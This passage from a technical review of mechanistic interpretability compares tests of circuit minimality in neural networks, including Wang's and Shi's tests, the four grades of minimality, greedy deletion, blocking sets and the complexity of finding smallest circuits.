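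### A statistical test for edges

The 2024 test by Shi and colleagues requires each edge in a circuit to matter more than edges they add to the circuit at random. It does not search over K. The procedure has three steps.

1. Remove one edge e from the intact circuit and measure the change in the task score on each example. The average size of this change is δ(e, C) = E|s(C(x), y) − s(C₋ₑ(x), y)|, where s is the score, y is the correct answer and C₋ₑ is the circuit without e.
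2. Add a random path from the network's input to its output, with at least one edge that is new to the circuit. Remove one of the new edges at random and measure δ in the same way. Repeating this gives a reference distribution of the effects of edges that are presumably irrelevant.
3. Start from the null hypothesis that e has a larger effect than more than 90% of the reference edges. If the data contradict this at a significance level of 0.05, e is unnecessary.

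Testing all of a circuit's many edges at the 0.05 level would produce some false alarms. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by the number of edges tested. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole circuit to at most 5%. A circuit fails if at least one edge still tests as unnecessary after the correction.

The test presumes that each edge matters until the data show otherwise, so a pass means only that the researchers found no clear evidence that the edge is unnecessary. With enough data, this leniency is slight. For a circuit of 1,000 edges and a reference distribution of 10,000, an edge counts as unnecessary unless it has a larger effect than at least about 89% of the reference edges.

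The comparison also assumes that the random paths are irrelevant. If a circuit is incomplete, as the IOI circuit is, a random path might carry something useful, which would make the reference effects larger and the test harder to pass.

Shi and colleagues applied the test to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, so their true circuits were known in advance, and both passed. The other four came from trained models:

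| Circuit | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Name the recipient | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail |
| Induction | 2-layer transformer | Continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text | Pass |
| Docstring | 4-layer transformer | Give the next argument name in a Python function's documentation | Pass |

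The docstring result is uncertain. The main text reports a pass, but an appendix states that only the induction circuit and the two compiled circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differed significantly from the reference edges. Even the main text notes that a few docstring edges can be removed without reducing faithfulness. It attributes this to random edges having almost no effect in this small model, so an edge can have a larger effect than they do and still contribute very little.

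The researchers also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects, to see how many each circuit could do without at once. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges with little or no loss of faithfulness. This is stronger evidence of unnecessary edges than the minimality test provides, because edges with negligible individual effects could still matter together. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, which they connect with the negative name movers.

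### Why the two tests disagree about the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit passes Wang and colleagues' test but fails Shi and colleagues'. The results are consistent because the tests differ in the knockout set, the unit and the threshold.

The two-chain network isolates the effect of the knockout set. Each chain has three edges, which run from the input to its first component, from the first component to the second, and from the second to the output. In the circuit {a1, a2, b1, b2}, removing any one edge leaves the other chain intact, so δ = 0. Removing a random path through the idle component z also has an effect of 0. No edge has a larger effect than the random path, so all six count as unnecessary under the edge test, although removing them all would destroy performance on the task. All four components pass the minimality test because K can break one chain before the test removes a component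 of the other. Backup heads in the IOI circuit are in a similar position.

Testing heads and testing edges can give different results because a useful head can have many useless connections. A head in a late layer reads from dozens of earlier components. If only two of its 40 incoming edges carry relevant information, the head can pass the minimality test while the other 38 edges fail the edge test. Removing a fifth of the edges from the IOI circuit could therefore leave all its heads in place.

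Wang and colleagues set the threshold for each effect at a fixed share of the model's score, while Shi and colleagues base it on the effects of random edges. Under the edge test, an edge that changes the score by 2% fails if most random edges change it by 3%, and an edge that changes it by only 0.01% passes if random edges have no effect.

The experiments also used different knockouts. Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with averages, whereas Shi and colleagues replaced them with values from a sentence with other names. The edge test takes the absolute value of each change before averaging over examples, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel as they can in F.

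Shi and colleagues criticise the older test for having no reference distribution and for requiring an exhaustive search of circuits. The first is a real weakness, but only a fail requires an exhaustive search, because one successful K is enough for a pass. The edge test, however, penalises redundancy, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the most compact circuit that does the task. If the aim is to describe everything the model uses, including its backups, the edge test would reject parts that belong in the description.

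### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

Both studies are early work. The IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and the other circuits in the 2024 study come from even smaller transformers. Neither version of the test has become standard in papers from 2025 and 2026, and some of these papers use "minimality" to mean something else.

Chhabra and colleagues (2025) kept Wang and colleagues' version, in which each component can have its own K. Other papers remove components only from the intact circuit, so K is empty. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that writes mathematical formulas to fit data. They call a circuit minimal if removing any single component leaves it at least δ away from the full model's performance, where δ is also the largest gap they allow for a faithful circuit. This is essentially local minimality,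 which Hadad and colleagues also adopt. Under this rule, the less faithful the circuit is, the less each component has to contribute. If δ is 0.10 and the circuit performs 0.09 below the model, a component that adds only 0.01 passes.

Larger circuits do badly on the minimality test when the threshold is fixed and K is empty. Senthil Kumar removed edges one at a time and counted those whose removal reduced accuracy by at least 0.05. The median share of such edges was 0% in circuits from models without the extra training and 100% in the retrained models' circuits with at most eight edges.

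Gao and Gao removed single heads from the whole network instead of from the circuit, and found none that was necessary. They call the criterion with a free choice of K weaker and did not test it. Their results from Llama-3.2-3B show how much a test with an empty K can miss. They knocked out 288 heads one at a time, and no removal changed the margin between the right and wrong labels by more than 0.12 nats (a change of one nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e, about 2.7). When they knocked out the 24 heads that seemed to suppress the answer all at once, the margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

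Several recent papers do not test individual components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses "minimality" to mean the share of the network's edges that the circuit keeps, |C|/|E|, which measures the circuit's size but not whether any particular edge is needed. Arora and colleagues look for circuits that are faithful, complete and small.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a particle physics classifier, states that it includes no minimality test, but it does contain a related experiment. The researchers built their six-head circuit one head at a time and measured its AUC, a score of classification quality that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. Adding the fifth head raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947. This increase of 0.038 is the fifth head's minimality score when K contains only the sixth head. The experiment therefore gives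 one minimality score for each head, and the order in which the heads were added determines K.

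## Why a circuit can pass and still contain removable parts

Researchers can sometimes delete several components from a circuit without loss, even when every component passes the minimality test. This can happen through redundancy or cancellation. Redundant components do the same job in parallel, so removing one matters only once the other is gone. Components that cancel have opposite effects on the output, so removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not.

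The two-chain network is an example of redundancy. For an example of cancellation, suppose the output is the sum of component A, which gives the right answer, a second component that always outputs −1, and a third that always outputs +1. The table shows how far performance falls when one or both members of a pair are missing.

| Pair | Circuit | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Loss without both |
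|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 (redundant) | {a1, a2, b1, b2} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 and +1 (cancelling) | {A, −1, +1} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a1 and a2 (in series) | {a1, a2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Redundant components have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. Cancelling components have a joint effect smaller than the sum, but so do components in series, which need each other to work. A joint effect smaller than either separate effect is a clearer sign of cancellation. Senthil Kumar measured the effects of all pairs of edges in circuits from 48 runs and found interacting pairs in every circuit. In 87% of the strong interactions, the joint effect was below the sum. Senthil Kumar's explanation, which does not require cancellation, is that one edge can use up most of the margin between the right and wrong answers, leaving less for the other to change.

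### A pair that cancels

The cancellation example comes from Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post from the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, a training programme in AI alignment research. They use zero knockouts and give the following performances:

| Components running | Output | F |
|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | Correct | 1 |
| A | Correct | 1 |
| A, −1 | Too low by 1 | 0 |
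| A, +1 | Too high by 1 | 0 |
| Any set without A | Wrong | 0 |

The circuit {A, −1, +1} is the whole network, so it is faithful and complete by definition. It also passes the minimality test with K empty, because removing any one component lowers F from 1 to 0. But {A} meets all three criteria too. It is faithful because F({A}) = 1, and it passes the minimality test because removing A lowers F to 0. It is complete because {A} and the whole network both score 1 when K is empty and 0 when K = {A}.

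If adding components never lowered F, exact completeness and the minimality test would together determine a single circuit. That result does not apply here because adding the component −1 to {A} lowers F from 1 to 0. The component −1 also passes the test even though it is not in {A}, the only subset-minimal circuit in this network.

Even {A, −1} passes, although its performance is 0. The test uses absolute changes, so −1 gets a high score because removing it raises F to 1. A passes with K = {−1}. This circuit is incomplete, and deleting −1 makes it complete, which Niels and Iván find counterintuitive because "incomplete" suggests that something is missing.

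They also consider a pair that does not cancel perfectly and adds a little harmful noise. The full circuit would still pass, but {A} would do the task slightly better. They call {A} "more faithful", but when faithfulness is measured by |F(M) − F(C)|, no circuit can be more faithful than the whole network, whose gap is always zero.

The example depends on the zero knockout. A mean knockout would replace −1 with its average, which is also −1, and resampling would also give −1, so neither would change anything. Both constant components would then score zero for every K and fail the test.

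Two components whose outputs vary with the input can still cancel each other after a mean knockout replaces both outputs with their averages. Hadad and colleagues construct a network with three hidden components that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) and x is between 0 and 1. Each component supplies one term, and the total is x. If the inputs are spread evenly, the average of ReLU(x) is 0.5. Replacing only the first term with this average gives 0.5 − x + x = 0.5, which is wrong for almost every input, but replacing both ReLU terms gives 0.5 − 0.5 + x = x, which is always correct. With resampling, the two replacements cancel only if they come from the same alternative input.

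Trained networks contain looser versions of both patterns. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites a very sparse, faithful language-model circuit in which no single edge is indispensable, so even a small circuit can be redundant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier findings of components that oppose others. One head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever word the model is predicting, and some late neurons counteract an earlier head and do so less when researchers ablate it.

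It can be hard to tell a backup from a counterweight of this kind. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1. A backup may have started to add 2, or a later component that was subtracting 2 in response to the head may have stopped. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* points out that a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in its input. Removing the other component from the intact network would help, because the score would stay the same if that component were an idle backup and rise by 2 if it were a counterweight. In neither case can the two components be removed together without changing the score, as the pair −1 and +1 can. Removing the head and its counterweight together still lowers the score by 1.

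### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality for a faithful circuit C, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **Quasi-minimal:** C has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component makes C unfaithful.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of one or more components makes C unfaithful.
- **Smallest:** no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components than C.

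A circuit that meets one definition also meets the weaker ones, so a smallest circuit meets all four. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proposed quasi-minimality as a modest goal that an efficient algorithm can reach. A quasi-minimal circuit has one known component whose removal breaks it, but the rest of the circuit may be superfluous.

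Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Six components feed an XOR operation, written ⊕, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two identical inputs to XOR therefore cancel. The components are

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = 0.

The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do the two copies of x1 ⊕ x2, so the network outputs x2. A knockout sets a component to 0. A circuit is faithful only if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

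Hadad and colleagues offer {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as a circuit that is quasi-minimal but meets no stricter definition. They describe v1 as its single essential component. Checking the removals shows that this is a mistake:

| Removed | Remaining output | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | x2 = 1 |
| v2 or v3 | x1 ⊕ x2 | x1 = 1 |
| v4 or v5 | x1 | x1 and x2 differ |
| v2 and v3 | x2 | Never |
| v4 and v5 | x2 | Never |
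| v2, v3, v4 and v5 | x2 | Never |

Removing any one of the circuit's five components makes it unfaithful, so it is locally minimal as well as quasi-minimal. It is not subset-minimal, because removing four of them together leaves {v1}, the smallest circuit. The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v1 makes it unfaithful but removing v6 changes nothing.

Of the 64 subsets of the six components, 16 are faithful:

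| Grade | Number of circuits | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | All the faithful circuits |
| Locally minimal | 8 | Those without v6 |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v1}, {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} |
| Smallest | 1 | {v1} |

The circuit {v2, v4} computes x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2. Neither component is enough alone, so the circuit is subset-minimal, but it is twice the size of {v1} and shares no components with it.

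A subset-minimal circuit can be larger than the smallest one even without cancellation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) illustrates this with input features, using the formula x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3), which is true if x1 is true or if x2 and x3 both are. When all three are true, x1 alone guarantees the result, and so do x2 and x3 together. The sets {x1} and {x2, x3} are therefore both subset-minimal, but {x1} is smaller.

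However, a circuit can be locally minimal without being subset-minimal only if something like cancellation occurs. Suppose C contains a smaller faithful circuit S, and let v be a component of C outside S. If faithfulness is monotone, C∖{v} is faithful because it contains S, so C is not locally minimal. Therefore, under a monotone standard, every locally minimal circuit is subset-minimal, and checking single removals is enough to rule out removable groups.

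### Where the minimality test fits

Wang and colleagues' test does not correspond to any of the four grades. If a "high" score means a change large enough to make a faithful circuit unfaithful, every locally minimal circuit passes with K empty. With a fixed threshold, such as 1% of F(M), a locally minimal circuit could fail, because a change smaller than the threshold might make it unfaithful. A circuit that passes need not be locally minimal or even quasi-minimal, as the two chains show, and {a1, a2, b1} is quasi-minimal but fails the test.

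| Circuit | Passes the test | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, b1, b2} | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| {a1, a2, b1} | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| {A, −1, +1} | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| {v2, v4} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| {v1} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers use "local" in at least three ways. For Hadad and colleagues, a locally minimal circuit is one that no single deletion can improve. *Unifying Formal Explanations* calls subset-minimality "a local form of minimality", in contrast with the smallest possible size. For Adolfi and colleagues, a local circuit matches the model on a known set of inputs, and a global circuit matches it on every possible input. The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is global in this last sense but only locally minimal in Hadad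 and colleagues' sense.

Wang and colleagues' minimality test checks one component at a time, possibly after others have been removed. A component can therefore pass even if the intact circuit doesn't need it. Passing also doesn't rule out removing several components together or finding a smaller faithful circuit, either inside this one or elsewhere in the network.

Passing the test also doesn't limit how much of the circuit is removable. Hadad and colleagues extend their ReLU example by adding any number of cancelling pairs to the component that outputs x. With 50 pairs, the circuit has 101 hidden components. Removing any one of them changes the output, so all 101 pass with K empty, yet 100 of them can be removed together. Redundancy can also make much of a circuit removable. In the layered road network, for example, 11 of the 40 roads are enough.

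### The level of detail

Whether a circuit passes can depend on how it is divided into components. Niels and Iván merge −1 and +1 into a single component O, which always outputs 0. The computation is unchanged, but the circuit is now {A, O}, and removing O has no effect whether A is running or not. O therefore fails, although −1 and +1 both passed when they were separate. Here, the test misses the removable parts when the circuit is divided more finely.

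They also try a finer description, in which −1 and +1 feed a new component Σ that outputs their sum. They conclude that Σ fails Wang and colleagues' test, since removing it is equivalent to removing the whole cancelling pair. That is correct only if K is empty. With K = {−1}, Σ outputs +1 and F is 0, while removing Σ as well raises F to 1. Σ therefore passes the test, and so does the whole circuit. However, the circuit is no longer locally minimal, because Σ can be removed without loss.

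Merging can also hide redundancy. If a1 and b1 in the two-chain network become one component and a2 and b2 become another, the network has two components in series, and both are necessary. The four parts now form a smallest circuit, although they met none of the four grades before merging.

The choice of components also affects measurements on trained models. Senthil Kumar's circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small has a median of 58 edges when each attention head is a separate component. An earlier version that treated each block of heads as one component has 13. Neither count includes the computation inside the components, so a claim that a circuit is minimal holds only for a stated level of detail.

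### Testing groups of components

Niels and Iván propose calculating the minimality score for every subset G of a circuit instead of for each individual component. They do not specify whether each G may have its own knockout set K, and the answer makes a large difference.

If K must be empty, every group has to matter in the intact circuit. For a faithful circuit, this amounts to subset-minimality. The test rejects {A, −1, +1} because the group {−1, +1} is removable, but it also rejects any circuit with a backup. Niels and Iván also give an example of this, in which component A does half of a task and either B1 or B2 can do the other half. Normally B1 inhibits B2, but B2 takes over when B1 is gone. The circuit {A, B1, B2} fails because B2 is removable. The circuits {A, B1} and {A, B2} are subset-minimal but incomplete, because removing B1 or B2 breaks the circuit that contains it but not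 the full network. No circuit in this network is both subset-minimal and complete.

One solution is to count a group as removable only if the remaining circuit is both faithful and complete. B2 then has to stay because {A, B1} is incomplete, but −1 and +1 can go because {A} is complete. Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against requiring backups.

The other version lets each group have its own K, drawn from the rest of the circuit. This keeps backups and still rejects the cancelling pair, because removing −1 and +1 together has no effect whether or not A is knocked out.

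| Circuit | Single components, any K | Groups, K empty | Groups, any K |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B1, B2} | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| {A, −1, +1} | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Under a monotone standard, allowing any K makes the group test redundant. Suppose a component v passes with some K, and let G be any group containing v. The part of K outside G can serve as the new knockout set. The circuit is faithful before G is removed, because every component that ran with K knocked out still runs. It is unfaithful afterwards, because v and everything in K are gone. So if every single component passes, every group does too, and this version of the test can find removable groups only where monotonicity fails.

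The computation needed for both versions grows quickly with circuit size. Calculating every score takes one measurement of F for each subset of the circuit, or about 67 million for the IOI circuit. Checking completeness as well would roughly double that number, since it also requires F(M∖K) for every subset K of the circuit.

Smaller circuits make exhaustive tests practical. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 circuits from the retrained models, each with at most 13 edges, for a total of 5,952 subsets. Eleven circuits were subset-minimal. Seven of the other eight had one to three removable edges, and the last had 12 edges although three were enough. In the unmodified models, the smallest circuit of comparable accuracy had 68 edges and the median had 416. Even at a million tests per second, checking all subsets of 68 edges would take about nine million years.

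Testing only pairs takes much less compute, with 325 pairs for 26 heads, but it can miss larger removable groups. If three constant components output +2, −1 and −1, removing any one or two of them changes the total, but removing all three does not.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) studies the strictest form of the group test, in which a network passes only if deleting any group of hidden units changes the function it computes. For the common network types it considers, running this test is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks compute the same function. All known methods for that problem take exponential time in the worst case.

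Even a network that passes this strict test can be larger than it needs to be. One of Wurm's examples computes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), using two hidden units. Deleting either unit or both changes the function, but a network with a direct connection from input to output can compute x with no hidden units. A group test cannot find that network because it only deletes existing parts.

There is also a case for keeping cancelling components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into small components, requires every subset that includes the important components to reproduce the model's output on a given input. If two components can be removed together but not separately, it counts both as important. By this standard, {A} does not adequately account for the network in Niels and Iván's example, because adding only −1 to it gives the wrong answer. The requirement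 is monotone. If S meets it, so does any larger set containing S, because every set that contains the larger set also contains S. Under this requirement, {A, −1, +1} has no removable parts, whereas ordinary faithfulness allows −1 and +1 to be removed together.

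## Finding a smaller circuit and finding the smallest

Testing every subset of a circuit is practical only for very small circuits, so researchers usually shrink a circuit by greedy deletion, which removes one component at a time and never puts one back. The resulting circuit depends on the faithfulness standard and often on the order of removal.

### Greedy deletion

Hadad and colleagues describe the basic procedure as a single pass through the network:

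1. Start with the whole network and list its components in some order, for example from the last layer to the first.
2. Take the next component on the list. Remove it if the rest of the circuit is still faithful without it, and keep it otherwise.
3. Stop at the end of the list.

This takes one faithfulness test per component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so that means 144 tests, whereas testing every subset of heads would take more than 10^43.

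A single pass can keep a component that later removals make unnecessary. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three components, A = 10, p = 2 and n = −1, so the output is 11. Knockouts set a component to zero, and a circuit is faithful if its output is within 1 of 11. Testing p first, then n, then A gives:

| Component tested | Output without it | Gap from 11 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 9 | 2 | Keep |
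| n | 12 | 1 | Remove |
| A | 2 | 9 | Keep |

The pass ends with {A, p}, which is not locally minimal. With n gone, removing p gives an output of 10, which is close enough. A second pass removes p and leaves {A}.

Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating the pass until no more components can be removed always ends in a locally minimal circuit, because the final pass tests every remaining component against the final circuit and each removal fails. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, so a network of n components needs n(n+1)/2 tests, or 10,440 for 144 heads. For a single pass, they prove only that the circuit is quasi-minimal (the weakest of the four grades) at some point during the pass.

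Adolfi and colleagues introduced a much faster way to find a quasi-minimal circuit. The method puts the components in a fixed order, then uses binary search to find a point where removing the first k leaves a faithful circuit but removing the first k+1 does not. Component k+1 is then a known breaking point. The search halves the range at each step, so it takes about eight tests for 144 components.

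Greedy deletion cannot remove components that cancel each other, even with repeated passes. In the six-component XOR network, it removes v6 and then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. Every deletion order gives the same five-component circuit, although v1 alone computes the right answer.

### Order under a monotone standard

If faithfulness is monotone, this kind of cancellation cannot make greedy deletion fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

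Let C be the final circuit, and suppose it contains a smaller faithful circuit S. Then some component v is in C but not in S. When the pass tested v, the circuit still contained all of C, since the pass only removes components. The circuit without v therefore contained all of S, so it was faithful by monotonicity. The pass would have removed v, which contradicts v being in C.

Under a monotone standard, greedy deletion can also reach any subset-minimal circuit S if it tests the components outside S first. It removes each of them, because the remaining circuit still contains S and is therefore faithful. It then keeps every component of S, because S contains no smaller faithful circuit. So under this standard, the possible results of greedy deletion are exactly the subset-minimal circuits.

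The components that pass the minimality test are those in at least one subset-minimal circuit inside C, so a component passes exactly when at least one order of greedy deletion, starting from C, would keep it. It can therefore pass even if another order removes it.

In the two-chain network, the first component tested determines which chain the pass keeps. If that component is a1 or a2, the pass removes the whole a chain and keeps {b1, b2}. If it is b1 or b2, the pass keeps {a1, a2}.

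The results can also differ in size. Suppose a component P can do a task alone, and so can a chain of 25 other components. If the pass tests P first, it removes P and then has to keep all 25 components of the chain. If it tests any part of the chain first, it removes that part, the rest of the chain becomes useless, and the pass ends with {P}. A random order gives the larger circuit with probability 1/26. But if P is in the last layer and the pass works backwards through the layers, it gives the larger circuit every time.

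Some order always leads to a smallest circuit, but the procedure does not identify it. Hadad and colleagues used a fixed order in their experiments, from later layers to earlier ones, and noted that the order affects the result.

### Which standards are monotone

Ordinary zero and mean knockouts do not guarantee monotonicity, because a component can lower the score more than the value that replaces it. In the IOI circuit, for example, removing the two negative name mover heads raises the score from 2.62 to 4.07. If a circuit counts as faithful when its score is within 0.6 of the model's 3.56, adding these heads back makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

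Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which faithfulness is monotone. Instead of using one stand-in value for each component, they require the circuit to stay within a tolerance δ of the model for a whole range of inputs and a whole range of stand-ins. The stand-ins are the values that the knocked-out components take on some other input. There are two conditions:

- The range of inputs that supplies the stand-ins includes every input on which they test the circuit.
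- Any combination of component outputs, taken from different inputs in that range, also occurs together on some single input in the range. They call this being closed under concatenation.

Under these conditions, restoring a component v to normal operation cannot make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The value that v computes was already one of its possible replacement values, so the smaller circuit had to be faithful with v at that value too. The cases in which the larger circuit must be faithful are therefore a subset of those in which the smaller one already is.

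Their network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1, shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a circuit contains only the last term, and both ReLU terms take their values from another input x′. They still cancel, so the output is x + x′ − x′ = x, and the circuit is faithful. Restoring the first ReLU term changes the output to x + x − x′, which is usually wrong. Monotonicity fails because the two ReLU terms always have the same value in the original network, so a combination such as 0.2 and 0.7 never occurs there.

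If the terms could take values independently, the circuit with only the last term would be unfaithful, since the stand-ins would no longer cancel. The whole network would then be the only faithful circuit. The standard would be monotone, but the circuit would have to include the cancelling pair.

The second condition is very hard to meet in networks with several layers. The outputs of the first layer determine those of the second, so first-layer outputs from one input cannot in general occur together with second-layer outputs from another. If the components include a whole layer and a later component whose output varies, the condition fails. The theorem therefore guarantees little about deep networks, although a particular standard might still be monotone for one of them.

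### Blocking sets

Greedy deletion doesn't show how far its result is from the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues get a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit by looking for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit in the network. Under a monotone standard, a set is blocking exactly when the rest of the network is unfaithful without it, so checking each set takes only one test.

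To block the two-chain network, a set has to break both chains. There are four ways to do this with two components:

{a1, b1}, {a1, b2}, {a2, b1}, {a2, b2}.

Every larger blocking set contains one of these four. A hitting set shares at least one component with each of the four. No single component is in all of them. For example, a1 is missing from {a2, b1} and {a2, b2}. The only pairs that are hitting sets are {a1, a2} and {b1, b2}. These two smallest hitting sets are also the two smallest faithful circuits.

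This is an instance of a general duality. A faithful circuit must meet every blocking set, because a circuit that missed one would survive its removal. Conversely, if a set C is unfaithful, removing everything outside C leaves an unfaithful circuit, so under a monotone standard the removed components form a blocking set that C does not meet. Under such a standard, the smallest faithful circuits are therefore exactly the smallest hitting sets of all the blocking sets, and the smallest blocking sets are the smallest sets that meet every faithful circuit.

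Hadad and colleagues turn this into a search that tests all single components, then all pairs, then all triples and so on, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set. After each round, they compute a smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. If this hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because every faithful circuit must contain a component from each of those blocking sets.

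In the two-chain network, the first round finds no blocking sets, so the bound is 0. The second round tests six pairs and finds the four blocking sets, and the search ends with one of the two chains.

Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but existing solvers often handle it well in practice. Redundancy can be a bigger obstacle. If any 13 of 26 components are enough for the task, a blocking set must contain at least 14. A search limited to sets of at most three components would find no blocking sets, so its lower bound on circuit size would be 0, even though the smallest circuit has 13 components.

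### Results on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested greedy deletion on four image networks. Three classify digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), and the fourth helps to steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters (units that detect the same pattern across an image) in the others. They built each circuit from three images and knocked out components by setting them to zero.

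One version of the procedure checked faithfulness only on those images. The other also checked it on every slightly altered version of the images, using a verifier, a program that can prove properties of a network. The table gives averages.

| Network | Components | Size, images only | Size, verified | Time, images only | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 10 min |
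| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

(They give 31 as the number of neurons in the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

The verified circuits are only slightly larger but much more reliable. Of the circuits checked on images only, between 9.5% and 46.5% stayed faithful across all the slightly altered images, depending on the network. None of the circuits in the table is guaranteed to be subset-minimal, because the knockouts used a fixed value of zero.

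The choice of faithfulness measure affected circuit size much more than verification did. On the digit network, the images-only version kept an average of 5.2 neurons when the circuit had to preserve at least half of the model's margin between the top two classes. It kept 12.6 when the logit of the correct class had to stay within 2 of the model's, and 25.6 when every logit had to stay within 4. A claim to have found the smallest circuit therefore means little without the measure and the tolerance.

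They tested the lower bound in a separate experiment with 50 digit images, building one circuit for each. Here they required faithfulness over a range of inputs and a slightly wider range of stand-ins. The search for blocking sets stopped at sets of three neurons, so it checked at most 6,579 sets per image. No greedy circuit was smaller than its lower bound, and some matched it exactly. In some runs, the hitting set was itself a faithful circuit. The binary search was fastest but gave the largest circuits. Greedy deletion took longer and gave smaller ones, and the search for blocking sets was slowest.

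If the standard is monotone, a greedy circuit that matches the bound is a smallest circuit. However, the digit network has two hidden layers, so it does not strictly meet the second condition for monotonicity. Without monotonicity, a smaller faithful circuit could avoid one of the blocking sets, and the bound would then be wrong.

### How many minimal circuits there can be

When any 13 of 26 components are enough for a task and no 12 are, there are 10,400,600 minimal circuits. All of them have 13 components, so each is also a smallest circuit. Greedy deletion removes the first 13 components it tests and keeps the other 13, so testing them in a random order is equally likely to produce any of these circuits.

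No network with 26 components can have more, because one subset-minimal circuit cannot contain another. Sperner's theorem limits how many subsets of n items can be chosen without one containing another. The maximum is the number of ways to choose half the items, about 0.8 × 2^n/√n for large n. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the limit is about 1.5 × 10^42.

Bassan and colleagues prove that a single prediction can have on the order of 2^n/√n minimal explanations. These explanations are sets of input features that guarantee a classifier's output, not circuits, but a network in which any half of the components is enough has the same number of minimal circuits. Both results describe the worst case, and real networks may have far fewer minimal circuits.

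A network can have many smallest circuits even if none of its components duplicates another. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 26 components that vary independently between 0 and 1. If removed components can be replaced by any values in that range, removing k of them can change the output by up to k. With a tolerance of 10% of the output's range, or 2.6, a circuit can omit any two components but never three. The network therefore has 325 smallest circuits of 24 components each, one for every pair that can be omitted. With a tolerance of zero, only the whole network would be faithful.

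### What makes the smallest circuit hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues studied how the time needed to find circuits grows with network size. They used multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of successive layers of neurons, and treated each neuron as a component. A circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the network, either on one given input or on every possible input.

Several of their results involve NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

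| Problem | One given input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a subset-minimal circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find any subset-minimal circuit, whatever its size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Count the faithful circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
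| Is there a blocking set with at most k neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Finding one circuit that is faithful on every input is probably harder than finding one that is faithful on a single input. Checking a circuit on a single input takes one run, but checking it on every input may require searching for an input on which it fails. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of this form, in which some choice has to work in every case. The class #P contains counting problems, which are believed to be harder still.

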